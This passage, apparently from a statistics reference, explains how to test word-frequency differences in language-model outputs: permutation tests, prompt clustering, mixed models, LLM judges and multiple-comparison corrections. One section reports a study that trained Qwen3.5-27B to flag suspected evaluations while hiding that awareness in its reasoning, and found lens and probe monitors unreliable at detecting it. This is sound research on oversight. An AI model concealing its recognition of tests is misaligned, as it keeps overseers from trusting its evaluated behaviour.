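| Permutation test on whole outputs | 0.47 | 0.002 |

The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value the permutation test can produce. Mildenberger adds one to the number of extreme shuffles and one to the total, so the p-value is never zero. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.001. A researcher who tests hundreds of words against a much stricter threshold needs far more shuffles, and Mildenberger suggests millions.

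The test also assumes that the texts on both sides are of comparable length and type. It tests whether word counts and text lengths are distributed the same way in both groups, so longer answers about A could alone produce a small p-value. If each group mixes several types of text, Mildenberger suggests shuffling labels only within each type. This could work for a probe set with both questions and instructions, as long as both subjects have some of each.

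### Results on real corpora

Mildenberger compared 919 transcripts of Irish parliamentary debates from 2001 to 2010 with 925 from the decade before. By the usual G² test, about 40% of the 193,170 distinct words differed between the decades at the 0.05 level. Some of those differences must be real, so Mildenberger also assigned the transcripts to the two groups at random, 100 times, which left only chance differences. About 5% of words should then have differed at the 0.05 level, but in most of the random groupings the G² test found many more. The permutation tests rarely found more than expected.

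The correction can raise or lower the p-value. In a smaller example with Reuters news stories, it raised the p-value for "acquire" from 0.0003 to 0.0049 and lowered the p-value for the number "125" from 0.11 to 0.05.

Lijffijt and colleagues ran a similar check on six tests. They took the first 2,000 words of each of 400 texts, split the texts at random into two groups of 200, and repeated this 500 times for each of 3,302 words. If a test works, 10% of its p-values should be below 0.1, 50% below 0.5, and so on. The p-values from G² clearly departed from this pattern for 65% of words, including some of the most common and most evenly spread. The figure was 3.6% for the Wilcoxon test and a bootstrap test, both explained below.

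These results are for words that occur at least 50 times. For words that occur between 20 and 50 times, the Wilcoxon test also failed the check in nearly half of cases. In 4,000 words of model output, most words occur far less often than that. A rare word can produce only a few different p-values, so they cannot follow a smooth distribution whatever the test. A permutation test is still valid for such words, because its false positive rate stays at or below the threshold, but it has little power.

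*Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) tested which of 32 measures produce useful keyword lists, using the task of finding verbs typical of academic writing. Each measure ranked 700 verbs in 100 separate pairs of small corpora, with about 260 academic and 260 fiction texts per pair. The paper scored each measure on coverage, the share of 223 known academic verbs that it placed in its top 223, and reliability, how closely its rankings agreed across the 100 pairs.

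| Measure | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcoxon rank-sum test | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Difference in text dispersion | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| G² | 0.48 | 0.81 |

About 80% of the keyness studies that Sönning surveyed relied on G². Counting by text did not always help. The difference between two overall word frequencies ranked second among the measures of frequency difference, ahead of the same difference averaged over texts. Sönning suggests that simple averages give too much weight to short texts. The list of 223 verbs was also compiled using both frequency and dispersion, which may favour measures that reflect both.

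A claim that a model treats two subjects differently is a hypothesis, so valid p-values matter. Sönning argues that researchers have worried too much about them, but the reason given is that people who use keywords want a good list and are not testing hypotheses. P-values can differ enormously depending on the test. In Sönning's toy example, a word occurs 130 times in ten texts and 22 times in ten others. G² gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, the Wilcoxon test gives 0.022, and a test that counts only the texts containing the word gives 0.155.

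### Repeated samples from one prompt

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a researcher can get ten different outputs from one prompt. Counting 20 prompts with ten samples each as 200 observations can make a result from one prompt look like strong evidence. If one prompt on A produces "risk" in all ten of its outputs and no other prompt does, Fisher's test on 10 of 200 outputs against 0 of 200 gives a p-value of 0.002.

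How much the extra samples are worth depends on how similar they are. Let ρ (rho) be the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in some measurement that lies between prompts as opposed to between samples from the same prompt. If the total variance is σ², the average of m samples from one prompt has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m]

because more samples average out only the part that varies within the prompt. With m independent outputs, the variance would be σ² / m. Dividing one by the other gives the design effect:

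design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten samples per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 outputs are equivalent to about 36 independent ones (200 / 5.5). With 100 samples per prompt, the 2,000 outputs would still be equivalent to just under 40, and taking even more samples per prompt could not raise the total above 40. The researcher could do as well with 40 different prompts sampled once each.

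ρ depends on what is being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on ten versions of a prompt asking for uses of a plastic bottle, sampling each version 100 times per model. Within a single model, ρ is about 0.82 for the originality of the ideas and 0.31 for the number of ideas (calculated for this reference from the paper's results). At those values, 20 prompts with ten samples each would be equivalent to about 24 independent outputs for originality and 53 for the number of ideas. All ten prompts set the same task, so ρ could be quite different for a probe set that covers a whole subject.

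Repeated samples are still useful. Haase and colleagues warn that with only one sample per prompt, random variation can look like an effect of the prompt. A simple way to use repeated samples is to average all the samples for each prompt, then compare the 20 averages on A with the 20 on B.

### Paraphrases, tokens and layers

Twenty prompts can also provide fewer than 20 independent observations. Suppose the prompts on A consist of five paraphrases of each of four templates, and ρ between paraphrases of the same template is 0.5. The design effect is then 3, so the 20 prompts carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

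Paraphrases of a prompt can also change the results in ways that are hard to predict. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4, an older model, how many times "mango" appeared in a list. With ten-item lists, it was right 89.0% of the time when the question came before the list and 96.6% when the list came first. With 15 items, the figures were 61.2% and 88.6%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margin of error for the 89.0% is only about 2.7 percentage points. That margin accounts for the random choice of lists but not for the choice of wording, and testing more lists would shrink it without fixing that omission. However many times a researcher samples or fills in a single template, the result may be due to the template rather than the subject being studied.

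If ρ were 0.5, the 5,000 readouts from one 200-token prompt at 25 layers would be worth only about two independent observations. The formula assumes that any two readouts from a prompt are equally similar, although readouts from neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than those from distant ones.

Activations from a single response have much in common. In one demonstration, a researcher gave a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam used to test language models. The researcher recorded the layer 10 activation for every token of the 50 responses, more than 10,000 tokens, and trained a simple classifier to tell which response a token came from. On tokens left out of training, the classifier was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. The researcher found this figure suspiciously high, but a different type of classifier also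 reached 65%.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from each token's activation whether the model's final answer will be correct. All the tokens in a response have the same label. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the probe can score well by recognizing the response, without learning anything about correctness. To prevent this, the researcher should put all the tokens from a response on the same side of the split, or keep just one token per response.

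### Clark's fallacy

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a general form of this mistake, the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Ball and colleagues retell its central thought experiment, which Coleman had proposed in 1964. Two experimenters test whether people perform a task, such as spelling, better on nouns or on verbs, when in fact there is no difference. Each experimenter chooses a set of nouns and a set of verbs, tests many people on them, and gets a significant result, but one concludes that nouns are easier and the other that verbs are.

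Both experimenters did their arithmetic correctly. Some words are easier than others, so any particular 20 nouns will probably be a little easier or harder than any particular 20 verbs, and with enough participants the difference will be statistically significant. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) describes this as each experimenter treating 20 words as though they were the entire population. The results support claims about those words, but not about nouns and verbs in general.

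The experimenters treated words as a fixed effect, which assumes that the particular choice of words doesn't matter or that no other words are of interest. They should have treated words as a random effect, a sample from a larger population whose members vary. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for variation only among participants, or only among words, could exceed their intended false positive rate by a factor of ten or more in extreme cases.

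In a study of a language model, prompts take the place of the words and repeated samples that of the participants. If a researcher samples each of the 40 prompts 1,000 times, the rate of "risk" will almost certainly differ significantly between A and B, because no two sets of 20 prompts have exactly the same average rate. Someone else with 40 new prompts could find an equally significant difference in the other direction. A claim about subject A covers every prompt that anyone might write about it, so the test must compare the difference between A and B with the variation among prompts on the same subject.

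A claim about how language models in general treat a subject needs a sample of models as well as a sample of prompts. In the experiment by Haase and colleagues, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality.

### Mixed models and the cluster bootstrap

A mixed model is a regression that contains both fixed and random effects. For repeated samples from prompts on two subjects, it can be written as

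y = β₀ + β₁ × A + u + ε

where y is the measurement for one output, A is 1 for prompts on subject A and 0 for prompts on B, and β₁ is the difference that the researcher wants to know. The term u is a random amount shared by all the outputs from one prompt, and ε is a random amount specific to each output. The software estimates how much u and ε vary, and ρ is the variance of u divided by the sum of the two variances. If prompts on the same subject differ a lot, the uncertainty about β₁ is large, however many samples each prompt has.

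When every prompt has the same number of samples, a mixed model gives essentially the same answer as comparing the prompts' averages, which is easier to explain. Mixed models are more useful when the data have several overlapping groupings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives code for a model with two random effects, one for the prompt and one for the session in which the language model answered. If each prompt template appears with both subjects, the effect of the subject can also vary between templates, and the workflow recommends including this variation where the software can fit it. Benito-Santos and colleagues used mixed models to compare performance in English and Spanish, treating the language models they tested as a sample from a larger population.

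Standard mixed models assume that the random amounts follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a word that is missing from 34 of 40 outputs. Versions for counts exist, but a few dozen prompts provide little information about how much prompts vary.

A cluster bootstrap needs no such assumption. The researcher draws 20 prompts on A at random from the original 20, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of a prompt's outputs each time it is drawn. The researcher then does the same for B, calculates the difference, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. In the invented data, "risk" occurs 5 more times per 1,000 words on A than on B, and the bootstrap interval runs from about 1 fewer to 15 more. The interval is this wide because 36% of the draws leave out the output with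 nine uses, while others include it two or three times.

The bootstrap can only reuse prompts already in the study. If one prompt in 50 on subject B would also produce an output full of "risk", a set of 20 will probably not include one, so the interval will not account for such outputs. Intervals from small probe sets therefore tend to be too narrow.

### When the prompts are the whole population

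Sometimes the tested prompts are the only ones of interest. A company might want to know how a model answers the 20 questions that its customers choose from a menu, or a regulator might specify a fixed set of test prompts. It is then correct to treat the prompts as fixed, and more samples per prompt do provide more evidence. If the prompt that produced "risk" nine times keeps producing it at that rate when the researcher samples it many more times, the outputs on A do contain more "risk" than those on B for these 40 prompts. Similarly, Mildenberger allows that in keyness analysis it may be appropriate to treat the reference corpus as fixed and only the target as a sample.

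A researcher who treats 20 medical prompts as the whole population can draw conclusions only about how the model responds to those 20 prompts, not about whether it hedges more on medical topics in general.

A more radical objection is that prompts are not a random sample either. In *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*, Koplenig (2019) questions the assumptions that let linguists infer facts about a language from a corpus. Probe sets are open to the same criticism. One person often writes all the prompts, with similar phrasing and ideas of what the subject includes, and no test can measure how they differ from the prompts other people would have written. If anything, this makes a p-value calculated by prompt too optimistic, so the objection is a poor reason to go back to counting words. It is better to collect prompts from several people or from real users, and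 to say which population they are supposed to represent.

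## Moving from words to categories

If "risk", "harm" and "warning" are more frequent in the outputs on subject A, concluding that the model's outputs on A are about danger requires two further assumptions. The first is that other words for danger would show the same pattern, and the second is that these three words refer to danger in those outputs. A test on a single word checks neither assumption.

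### A category made from noise

Suppose the 400 words include 32 that someone might connect with danger. Each occurs four times, and the subject has no effect on any of them, so every occurrence is equally likely to fall on A or B. (As before, figures for invented data are calculations made for this reference.) On average, chance divides the words like this:

| Uses on A and B | 4 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
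|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

Together, the 32 words occur 64 times on each subject. But a researcher who starts from a list of words that favour A will see only the ten words in the first two columns. Those ten occur 32 times on A and 8 times on B, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.0002. This repeats the non-independence error, because the p-value is valid only if the words were chosen without looking at the counts.

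Testing by prompt does not solve this problem. The researcher also needs to include the other 22 words, which means listing every word for danger before looking at how each one divides. A permutation test can also account for the selection, but only if the researcher can state it as a rule, because nobody can repeat a choice made by eye on thousands of shuffles. After each shuffle, a program would again pick the danger words that lean towards A and add up their uses. The shuffled totals would be about as uneven as 32 to 8, so the p-value would be near 0.5.

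Even with a complete list of words, a researcher still has to choose a category for them. If the words more common in A had not suggested danger, they might have suggested money, illness or doubt. This is one reason to commit to categories before seeing the outputs.

### When one word carries the category

Suppose the researcher fixes a list of five danger words in advance. The researcher can check whether the result depends on any single word by leaving out each one in turn and recalculating the difference.

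| Words counted | Uses on A | Uses on B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Without "risk" | 8 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Without "harm" | 17 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Without "threat" | 18 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Without "warning" | 18 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Without "unsafe" | 19 | 7 | 2.7 |

The p-value is 0.04 for all five words and 0.79 without "risk", so the other four words provide almost no evidence that the model mentions danger more often on A. If A is investment, "risk" may be a technical term. A test that leaves out "risk" should also leave out related forms such as "risks" and "risky", since their counts are likely to rise and fall for the same reason.

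The same check works for outputs. If the output with nine uses of "risk" has no other danger words, removing it leaves 11 danger words in 1,900 words on A and 8 in 2,000 words on B.

A false category can still pass a check that leaves out one word at a time. If the researcher drops any one of the ten words picked from noise, the other nine still occur at least 28 times on A and at most 8 times on B. The check can detect dependence on a single word, but it can't detect that the researcher chose all the words because of their counts.

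### Dictionaries and semantic tags

Assigning words or texts to categories is called coding. The simplest method uses a fixed dictionary, which lists words for each category, and a program that counts how often those words appear in a text. This method always gives the same result for the same text, even when that result is wrong.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* shows that a dictionary can match far more text than the intended category. Its researchers searched the reasoning that Qwen3.5-27B, a language model from Alibaba, wrote before its answers on 16 benchmarks. Words such as "evaluate", "assessment" and "benchmark" appeared in 70% of 38,403 pieces of reasoning. The researchers also had another language model read a smaller sample for signs that Qwen thought it was being tested. That model judged that 9% attributed a testing purpose to the user and 10%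 described the question as test-like. The samples contain different mixtures of benchmarks, but neither of the second sample's rates exceeded 45% on any benchmark, so many of the dictionary's matches must have had another meaning, as when a model "evaluates" a mathematical expression. The paper uses the word searches only as rough proxies.

Human coders can check a dictionary by reading a random sample of its matches in context and counting how many are correct. They also need to read a sample of texts without matches to see what the dictionary misses. Both samples should cover both subjects, and the coders should not know which result the researcher expects.

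A semantic tagger assigns a category to nearly every word, using a large lexicon and the surrounding text. In 2008 Paul Rayson described how to calculate keyness on these tags by counting tags instead of words and computing G² in the same way. Combining words this way can reveal a pattern in words too rare to test individually. If five words about danger each occur twice on A and never on B, each has an exact p-value of 0.5, but the combined count of 10 to 0 gives 0.002.

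The tagger's categories exist before the study and the researcher tests all of them, so it is harder to build a category around the results. However, a category's combined count can still depend on one word or one output. The remedies are again to leave out one word at a time and to shuffle whole outputs.

Human coders can check a tagger by tagging a sample of words without seeing its tags. They should report the errors separately for each subject, because a tagger that files every "risk" under danger will make few errors in texts about cooking but many in texts about investment.

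The sparse autoencoder features that Jiang and colleagues use to compare texts work much like semantic tags, except that a language model wrote the labels. To test the method, they had a model rewrite 500 responses in 13 known tones, then compared the labels of the five most distinctive features with the real tone. The labels scored 0.80 on average, where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related. Some labels were completely wrong. For example, one of the top features for the "imaginative" tone was labeled as groups gathering to share stories. A feature can therefore detect a real difference even when its label names the wrong category.

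### Language models as judges

A language model can also code whole outputs. The researcher writes a definition of the category, and the model, usually called an LLM judge, classifies each output as fitting it or not. A good judge can distinguish investment risk from risk of injury and recognise a warning that contains none of the listed words, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a dictionary's.

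The judge in the evaluation study was GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. It received only the reasoning, without the prompt, the final answer, or the names of the benchmark and the model. It answered two yes-or-no questions and had to support each "yes" with exact quotations. Withholding the names is a form of blinding, which keeps expectations about a model or benchmark from influencing the judge. Blinding is harder when the groups differ by subject, because a text about investment reveals which group it came from. The researcher can still hide the hypothesis, mix the outputs from A and B, and mask obvious names.

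Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its answers with those of human coders. The percentage of matching answers can mislead when a category is rare. If 5% of outputs mention danger, a judge that always answers "no" agrees with an accurate human 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

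It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that always answers "no" scores 0.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) had a judge and two of the paper's authors decide whether each of 60 descriptions of a model's behaviour matched a given personality trait. The two people agreed on 77% of the descriptions (κ = 0.55). The judge agreed with one of them on 83% (κ = 0.67) and with the other on 77% (κ = 0.53). It was about as consistent with the people as they were with each other, but all three agreed on only 41 of the 60. When people disagree this often, the definition of the category probably needs work, which a better judge would not fix.

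In the evaluation study, one author labelled 50 pieces of reasoning for whether they showed any awareness of being tested, and agreed with the judge on 47. The judge was less accurate about the user's intentions, where the author confirmed 14 of the 18 cases it had flagged. The author found no missed cases in a sample of 15 pieces the judge had not flagged, but a sample that small would still contain no misses about one time in 20 if the judge missed something in 18% of such pieces.

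All 50 pieces also came from the original Qwen model, but the study used the judge to compare that model with a retrained version. The retrained model writes much shorter reasoning, so the judge could easily have a different error rate on its output.

### How coding errors change a difference

Suppose a share p of the outputs on a subject really mention danger. The coder catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The measured share is then

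s × p + f × (1 − p)

If s and f are the same for both subjects, the measured difference is (s − f) times the true difference. If s or f differs between them, the errors can create a difference, as in the second row of this table.

| True share on A and B | Correct cases caught (s) | Other outputs flagged (f) | Measured share on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 80% on both | 10% on both | 45% and 24% |
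| 20% and 20% | 80% on both | 15% on A, 5% on B | 28% and 20% |

In the first row, equal errors reduce a difference of 30 percentage points to 21. Such errors make a real difference harder to detect, but they cannot produce one where none exists. In the second row, unequal errors produce a difference of 8 points where none exists, and more data would not remove it, just as more data would not remove a confound.

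Unequal errors are likely when the subjects have different vocabularies or when answers on one subject are longer. The researcher can estimate s and f separately for each subject from human-coded samples, then recover the true share with (measured share − f) / (s − f). In the second row, this gives 20% for both subjects. These samples must be large because any error in s or f carries over to the result.

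### Adding up Jacobian lens probabilities

The evaluation study also tested whether categories of words in Jacobian lens readouts could reveal that a model suspects it is being evaluated when it doesn't say so. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol therefore labels each prompt as recognised or not. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using a lens fitted to the original model, for which the symbol has no special meaning.

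The largest word lists, or buckets, had 46 words for evaluation, such as "test", "benchmark" and "graded", and 23 for deployment (ordinary use), such as "user", "customer" and "production". A control bucket had 100 unrelated nouns, such as "bicycle" and "kettle". Each activation's score for a bucket was the logarithm of the bucket's total lens probability, averaged over 35 layers.

The researchers used the evaluation score alone, minus the control score, and minus the deployment score. Subtracting the control score removes changes that affect all words, such as the lens spreading its probability over more of the vocabulary. But the evaluation score minus the deployment score can rise because a deployment word such as "customer" has become less likely, even if no word for evaluation has become more likely.

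They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random answer with the symbol scores higher than a random answer without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best readout was evaluation minus deployment, taken just before the model began reasoning. The last column below gives results at the same point for a readout from Anthropic's earlier work, whose evaluation bucket contains only "fictional" and "simulation".

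| Benchmark | Prompts in the full run | Answers with § | AUC of the best readout (95% interval) | AUC of the Anthropic readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user prompts) | 2,000 | 14.8% | 0.821 (0.790–0.851) | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 6,509 | 63.2% | 0.777 (0.757–0.797) | 0.542 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests, most with test-like cues) | 1,800 | 11.7% | 0.657 (0.615–0.699) | 0.519 |
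| Triggers (harmful tasks with hints of a test) | 2,587 | 4.8% | 0.516 (0.454–0.578) | 0.446 |

The interval widths suggest that the AUCs were computed from at most about 2,000 prompts per benchmark (a calculation made for this reference). On Triggers, only about 100 of the answers to those prompts would contain the symbol.

The best readout's median AUC, 0.717, is probably too high. The researchers chose it as the best of 242 combinations (22 readouts at 11 positions) using the same results they report, and the confidence intervals do not account for this choice. The study also tested probes, the small classifiers described earlier, and compared them with 12 activation-space directions unrelated to evaluation. At the same position, the 95th percentile for those directions was 0.692, not far below the best lens result.

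The readout's result on BBH could reflect only the format of the prompt. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that difference alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. On WildChat, the deployment bucket includes "app", "product" and "help", so its score may partly depend on what the user is asking about.

One word can also dominate a sum of probabilities. If "test" has a probability of 0.02 and each of the other 45 words has 0.0001, "test" makes up 82% of the total. Leaving out one word at a time would show whether the WildChat result depends on the whole category or mostly on one word. The paper concludes that neither the lens nor the other methods it tested can reliably detect unspoken awareness of evaluation.

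### Three automated pipelines

Language models can also propose the categories. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an early system that does this. GPT-3 read samples from two collections of text and proposed 60 descriptions of how one differed from the other, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A second model then estimated whether each description was true of each text. The later pipelines of Jiang and colleagues and Pope and colleagues also propose differences and test them in separate steps, but their tests differ.

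| | Zhong and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Pope and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used for the test | The half used to propose descriptions, then a sample from the other half | The responses used to propose descriptions | Responses to held-out prompts |
| Coder | A language model, then people | A language model | A language model that does not know which model wrote the text |
| Rule for accepting a difference | p < 0.001 | More than 1 percentage point | False discovery rate of 5% |

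In the system built by Zhong and colleagues, the strict threshold removes most chance differences. It would let through an average of 0.06 false descriptions out of 60 if GPT-3 had proposed them without access to the texts. Its prompts did include some of the texts, but this matters little when each collection contains thousands. With 20 outputs per subject, the prompts could include them all, and the test would be circular. The human ratings of held-out texts protect against this and catch the second model's coding errors, but they are expensive, so people rated only some of the descriptions. Zhong and colleagues warn that the system finds correlations, so a description that passes every test may still result from a confound.

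Jiang and colleagues' second check catches features with misleading labels, but their 1-point rule does little to exclude differences caused by chance. Suppose a property occurs in 20% of responses from each of two models. With 1,000 independent responses per model, the measured difference would exceed 1 point in a given direction about 29% of the time. With 20 responses per model, it would do so about 42% of the time.

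The rule matters most for the paper's claims about what share of its hypotheses are valid. The most striking differences the paper reports are too large to be due to chance. For example, Grok-4 invited further interaction 46 percentage points more often than other leading models in a comparison on 1,000 prompts. An error by the judge could still affect that number. Jiang and colleagues checked one other finding, that newer OpenAI models personify objects more in role-play, by writing 185 new prompts, and they found the same trend.

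Pope and colleagues designed their pipeline to find side effects of modifying a language model. It gives the original and modified models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads 20 responses from each version and describes how they differ. A second model, the discriminator, then reads held-out responses one at a time and scores how well each fits the description of the original model. A rank-sum test checks whether the original model's responses score higher than the modified model's. The pipeline then limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false results among the accepted descriptions.

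This design catches descriptions that fit only the responses that suggested them. It also keeps all responses to the same prompt on one side of the split. In one test, which used a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, none of the descriptions passed on 135 groups of statements about personality and values. This is good evidence that the pipeline does not routinely report differences that don't exist.

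The pipeline protects less well against repeated sampling. TruthfulQA, one of its prompt sets, has 817 questions in 15 groups, or about 54 per group. The pipeline scores between 120 and 400 responses per description, so many of the responses must answer the same questions. The rank-sum test treats the responses as independent, which can make its p-values too small.

The choice of discriminator also affects how many descriptions are accepted. Pope and colleagues tried two alternatives on a model in which they had edited ten facts. The average number of accepted descriptions fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other. For a model with larger changes, the number was 53 with the original discriminator, 53 with the first alternative and 45 with the second. These results are consistent with coding errors hiding mainly the weaker differences.

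A description can also pass the test without naming the right category. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or someone who wants power. On average, 34.6 of 35 descriptions passed, but the judge found that only 65% identified the persona. Most of the others described a related but vaguer trait that still separated the two versions. Many descriptions also combine several differences, and one accurate part can be enough for the whole description to pass, just as "risk" accounted for the danger category's result.

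The last stage of the pipeline groups the accepted descriptions into broader themes but does not test them. For the model with ten edited facts, one theme was "ethical drift", a greater willingness to justify harm or deception. Four accepted descriptions that fit this theme have AUCs between 0.58 and 0.61. Another description, that the model recasts entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the USSR, has an AUC of 0.88. This effect also has a plausible cause, because one of the edits introduced Tirana, the Albanian capital, as an answer. The evidence for "ethical drift" is much weaker, and a language model created the category after seeing the results. Pope and colleagues suggest testing the themes in the same way as the descriptions.

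## Correcting for the number of comparisons

The pipeline of Pope and colleagues tests many descriptions at once, so it needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. If ten independent tests use a threshold of 0.05 and nothing really differs, the chance of at least one hit is 40%. A correction for multiple comparisons makes the threshold depend on the size of the family, which is the set of tests over which a researcher controls an error rate. (As before, figures for invented data are calculations made for this reference.)

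A correction can limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family of tests. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) because one mistake in a long list of findings often matters less than the proportion of mistakes. If nothing in the family really differs, every significant result is a false positive and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the FDR is the same or lower, so any procedure that limits the family-wise error rate also limits the FDR.

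The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over repeated studies. With an FDR of 5%, one study's list of findings might have no false results, while 30% of another's might be false.

### Four procedures

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 / m, where m is the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 0.05, because it cannot exceed the sum of the chances for the separate tests. This is true however the tests depend on one another, as long as each p-value is valid. Knowing that the tests are independent barely loosens the threshold, as the online notes *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explain. For 400 independent tests, the exact threshold is 0.000128 instead of 0.000125. A much looser threshold is possible only if the false positives tend to occur together.

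Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni by testing in steps:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), the next with 0.05 / (m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the ones before it are significant.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni under the same conditions. Suppose that m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. With at least 95% probability, all of their p-values are above 0.05 / m₀. At most m − m₀ other p-values can come before the first of these, so its threshold is at most 0.05 / m₀ and the procedure stops there or earlier, before rejecting any true null hypothesis. Holm's procedure also rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more. In one of Holm's examples, with ten tests,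 four large effects and two moderate ones, the chance of detecting both moderate effects is 44% with Bonferroni and 57% with Holm's procedure.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR to a chosen level q:

1. Order the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q / m, the second with 2q / m, the third with 3q / m, and so on.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. That one and all smaller ones are significant, even if some of them exceed their own thresholds.

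Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this works when the tests are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended the proof to a form of positive dependence in which, roughly, a high value on one test makes high values on the others more likely (*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, 2001). For any other kind of dependence, they divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, a sum that comes to 2.9 for ten tests and 6.6 for 400.

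Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.0005, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.024, 0.07, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Five are below 0.05. The table shows the thresholds for the six smallest, with q = 0.05. The other four are not significant under any procedure.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
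| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| Number significant | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Benjamini–Yekutieli rejects fewer hypotheses here than Bonferroni, even though the error rate it controls, the false discovery rate (FDR), is more lenient. Holm's procedure also controls the FDR under any dependence between the tests, so it is the better choice when only a few p-values are small, while Benjamini–Yekutieli does better when many are.

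Word counts don't clearly meet the conditions for Benjamini–Hochberg. In outputs of a fixed length, more of one word leaves less room for others, and in a top-10 readout each token that enters the list pushes another out. Both effects create negative dependence. The increase in the error rate is probably small in most cases because, according to Benjamini and Yekutieli, the dependence that would raise it to its theoretical maximum is bizarre and rare in practice. A researcher who needs a guarantee can use Holm's procedure or a permutation method.

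### "Risk" among 400 words

With 400 words to compare, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.000125 or less, which corresponds to a G² of at least about 14.7. The G² for "risk" is 7.9, far below that. With the 12 uses on A in 12 different outputs, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0022, which is also too high. A word that appears in two of the 20 outputs on B would have to appear in at least 15 of the 20 on A to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

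Holm's procedure makes almost no difference, because after one word passes, the threshold for the next rises only from 0.000125 to 0.0001253. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* makes the same point about any study with many variables and few real effects.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, whether "risk" passes depends on the other words' p-values. Its p-value of 0.0022 passes if at least 18 of the 400 words have p-values of 0.00225 or less, because the 18th threshold is 18 × 0.05 / 400. Under Benjamini–Yekutieli, about 116 words would need p-values that small.

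### Which tests belong to the family

The formulas depend on the number of tests, and deciding on that number is often harder than applying them. The table below uses the p-value of 0.0022 for "risk" and the Bonferroni threshold.

| What the researcher tested | Tests | Threshold | Does "risk" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" alone, chosen before seeing any outputs | 1 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Five danger words, chosen before seeing any outputs | 5 | 0.01 | Yes |
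| All 32 words that suggest danger | 32 | 0.0016 | No |
| All 400 words | 400 | 0.000125 | No |
| All 400 words in three models | 1,200 | 0.00004 | No |
| 400 tokens at 25 layers of three models | 30,000 | 0.000002 | No |

A useful rule is to count every test that could have produced the reported finding. If the researcher scanned 400 words and would have written about whichever one stood out, the family has 400 tests, even if the paper discusses only "risk". The same applies to categories. The five danger words together gave a p-value of 0.04, which passes only if the researcher tested no other category. If the researcher also looked at money, illness and doubt, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0125.

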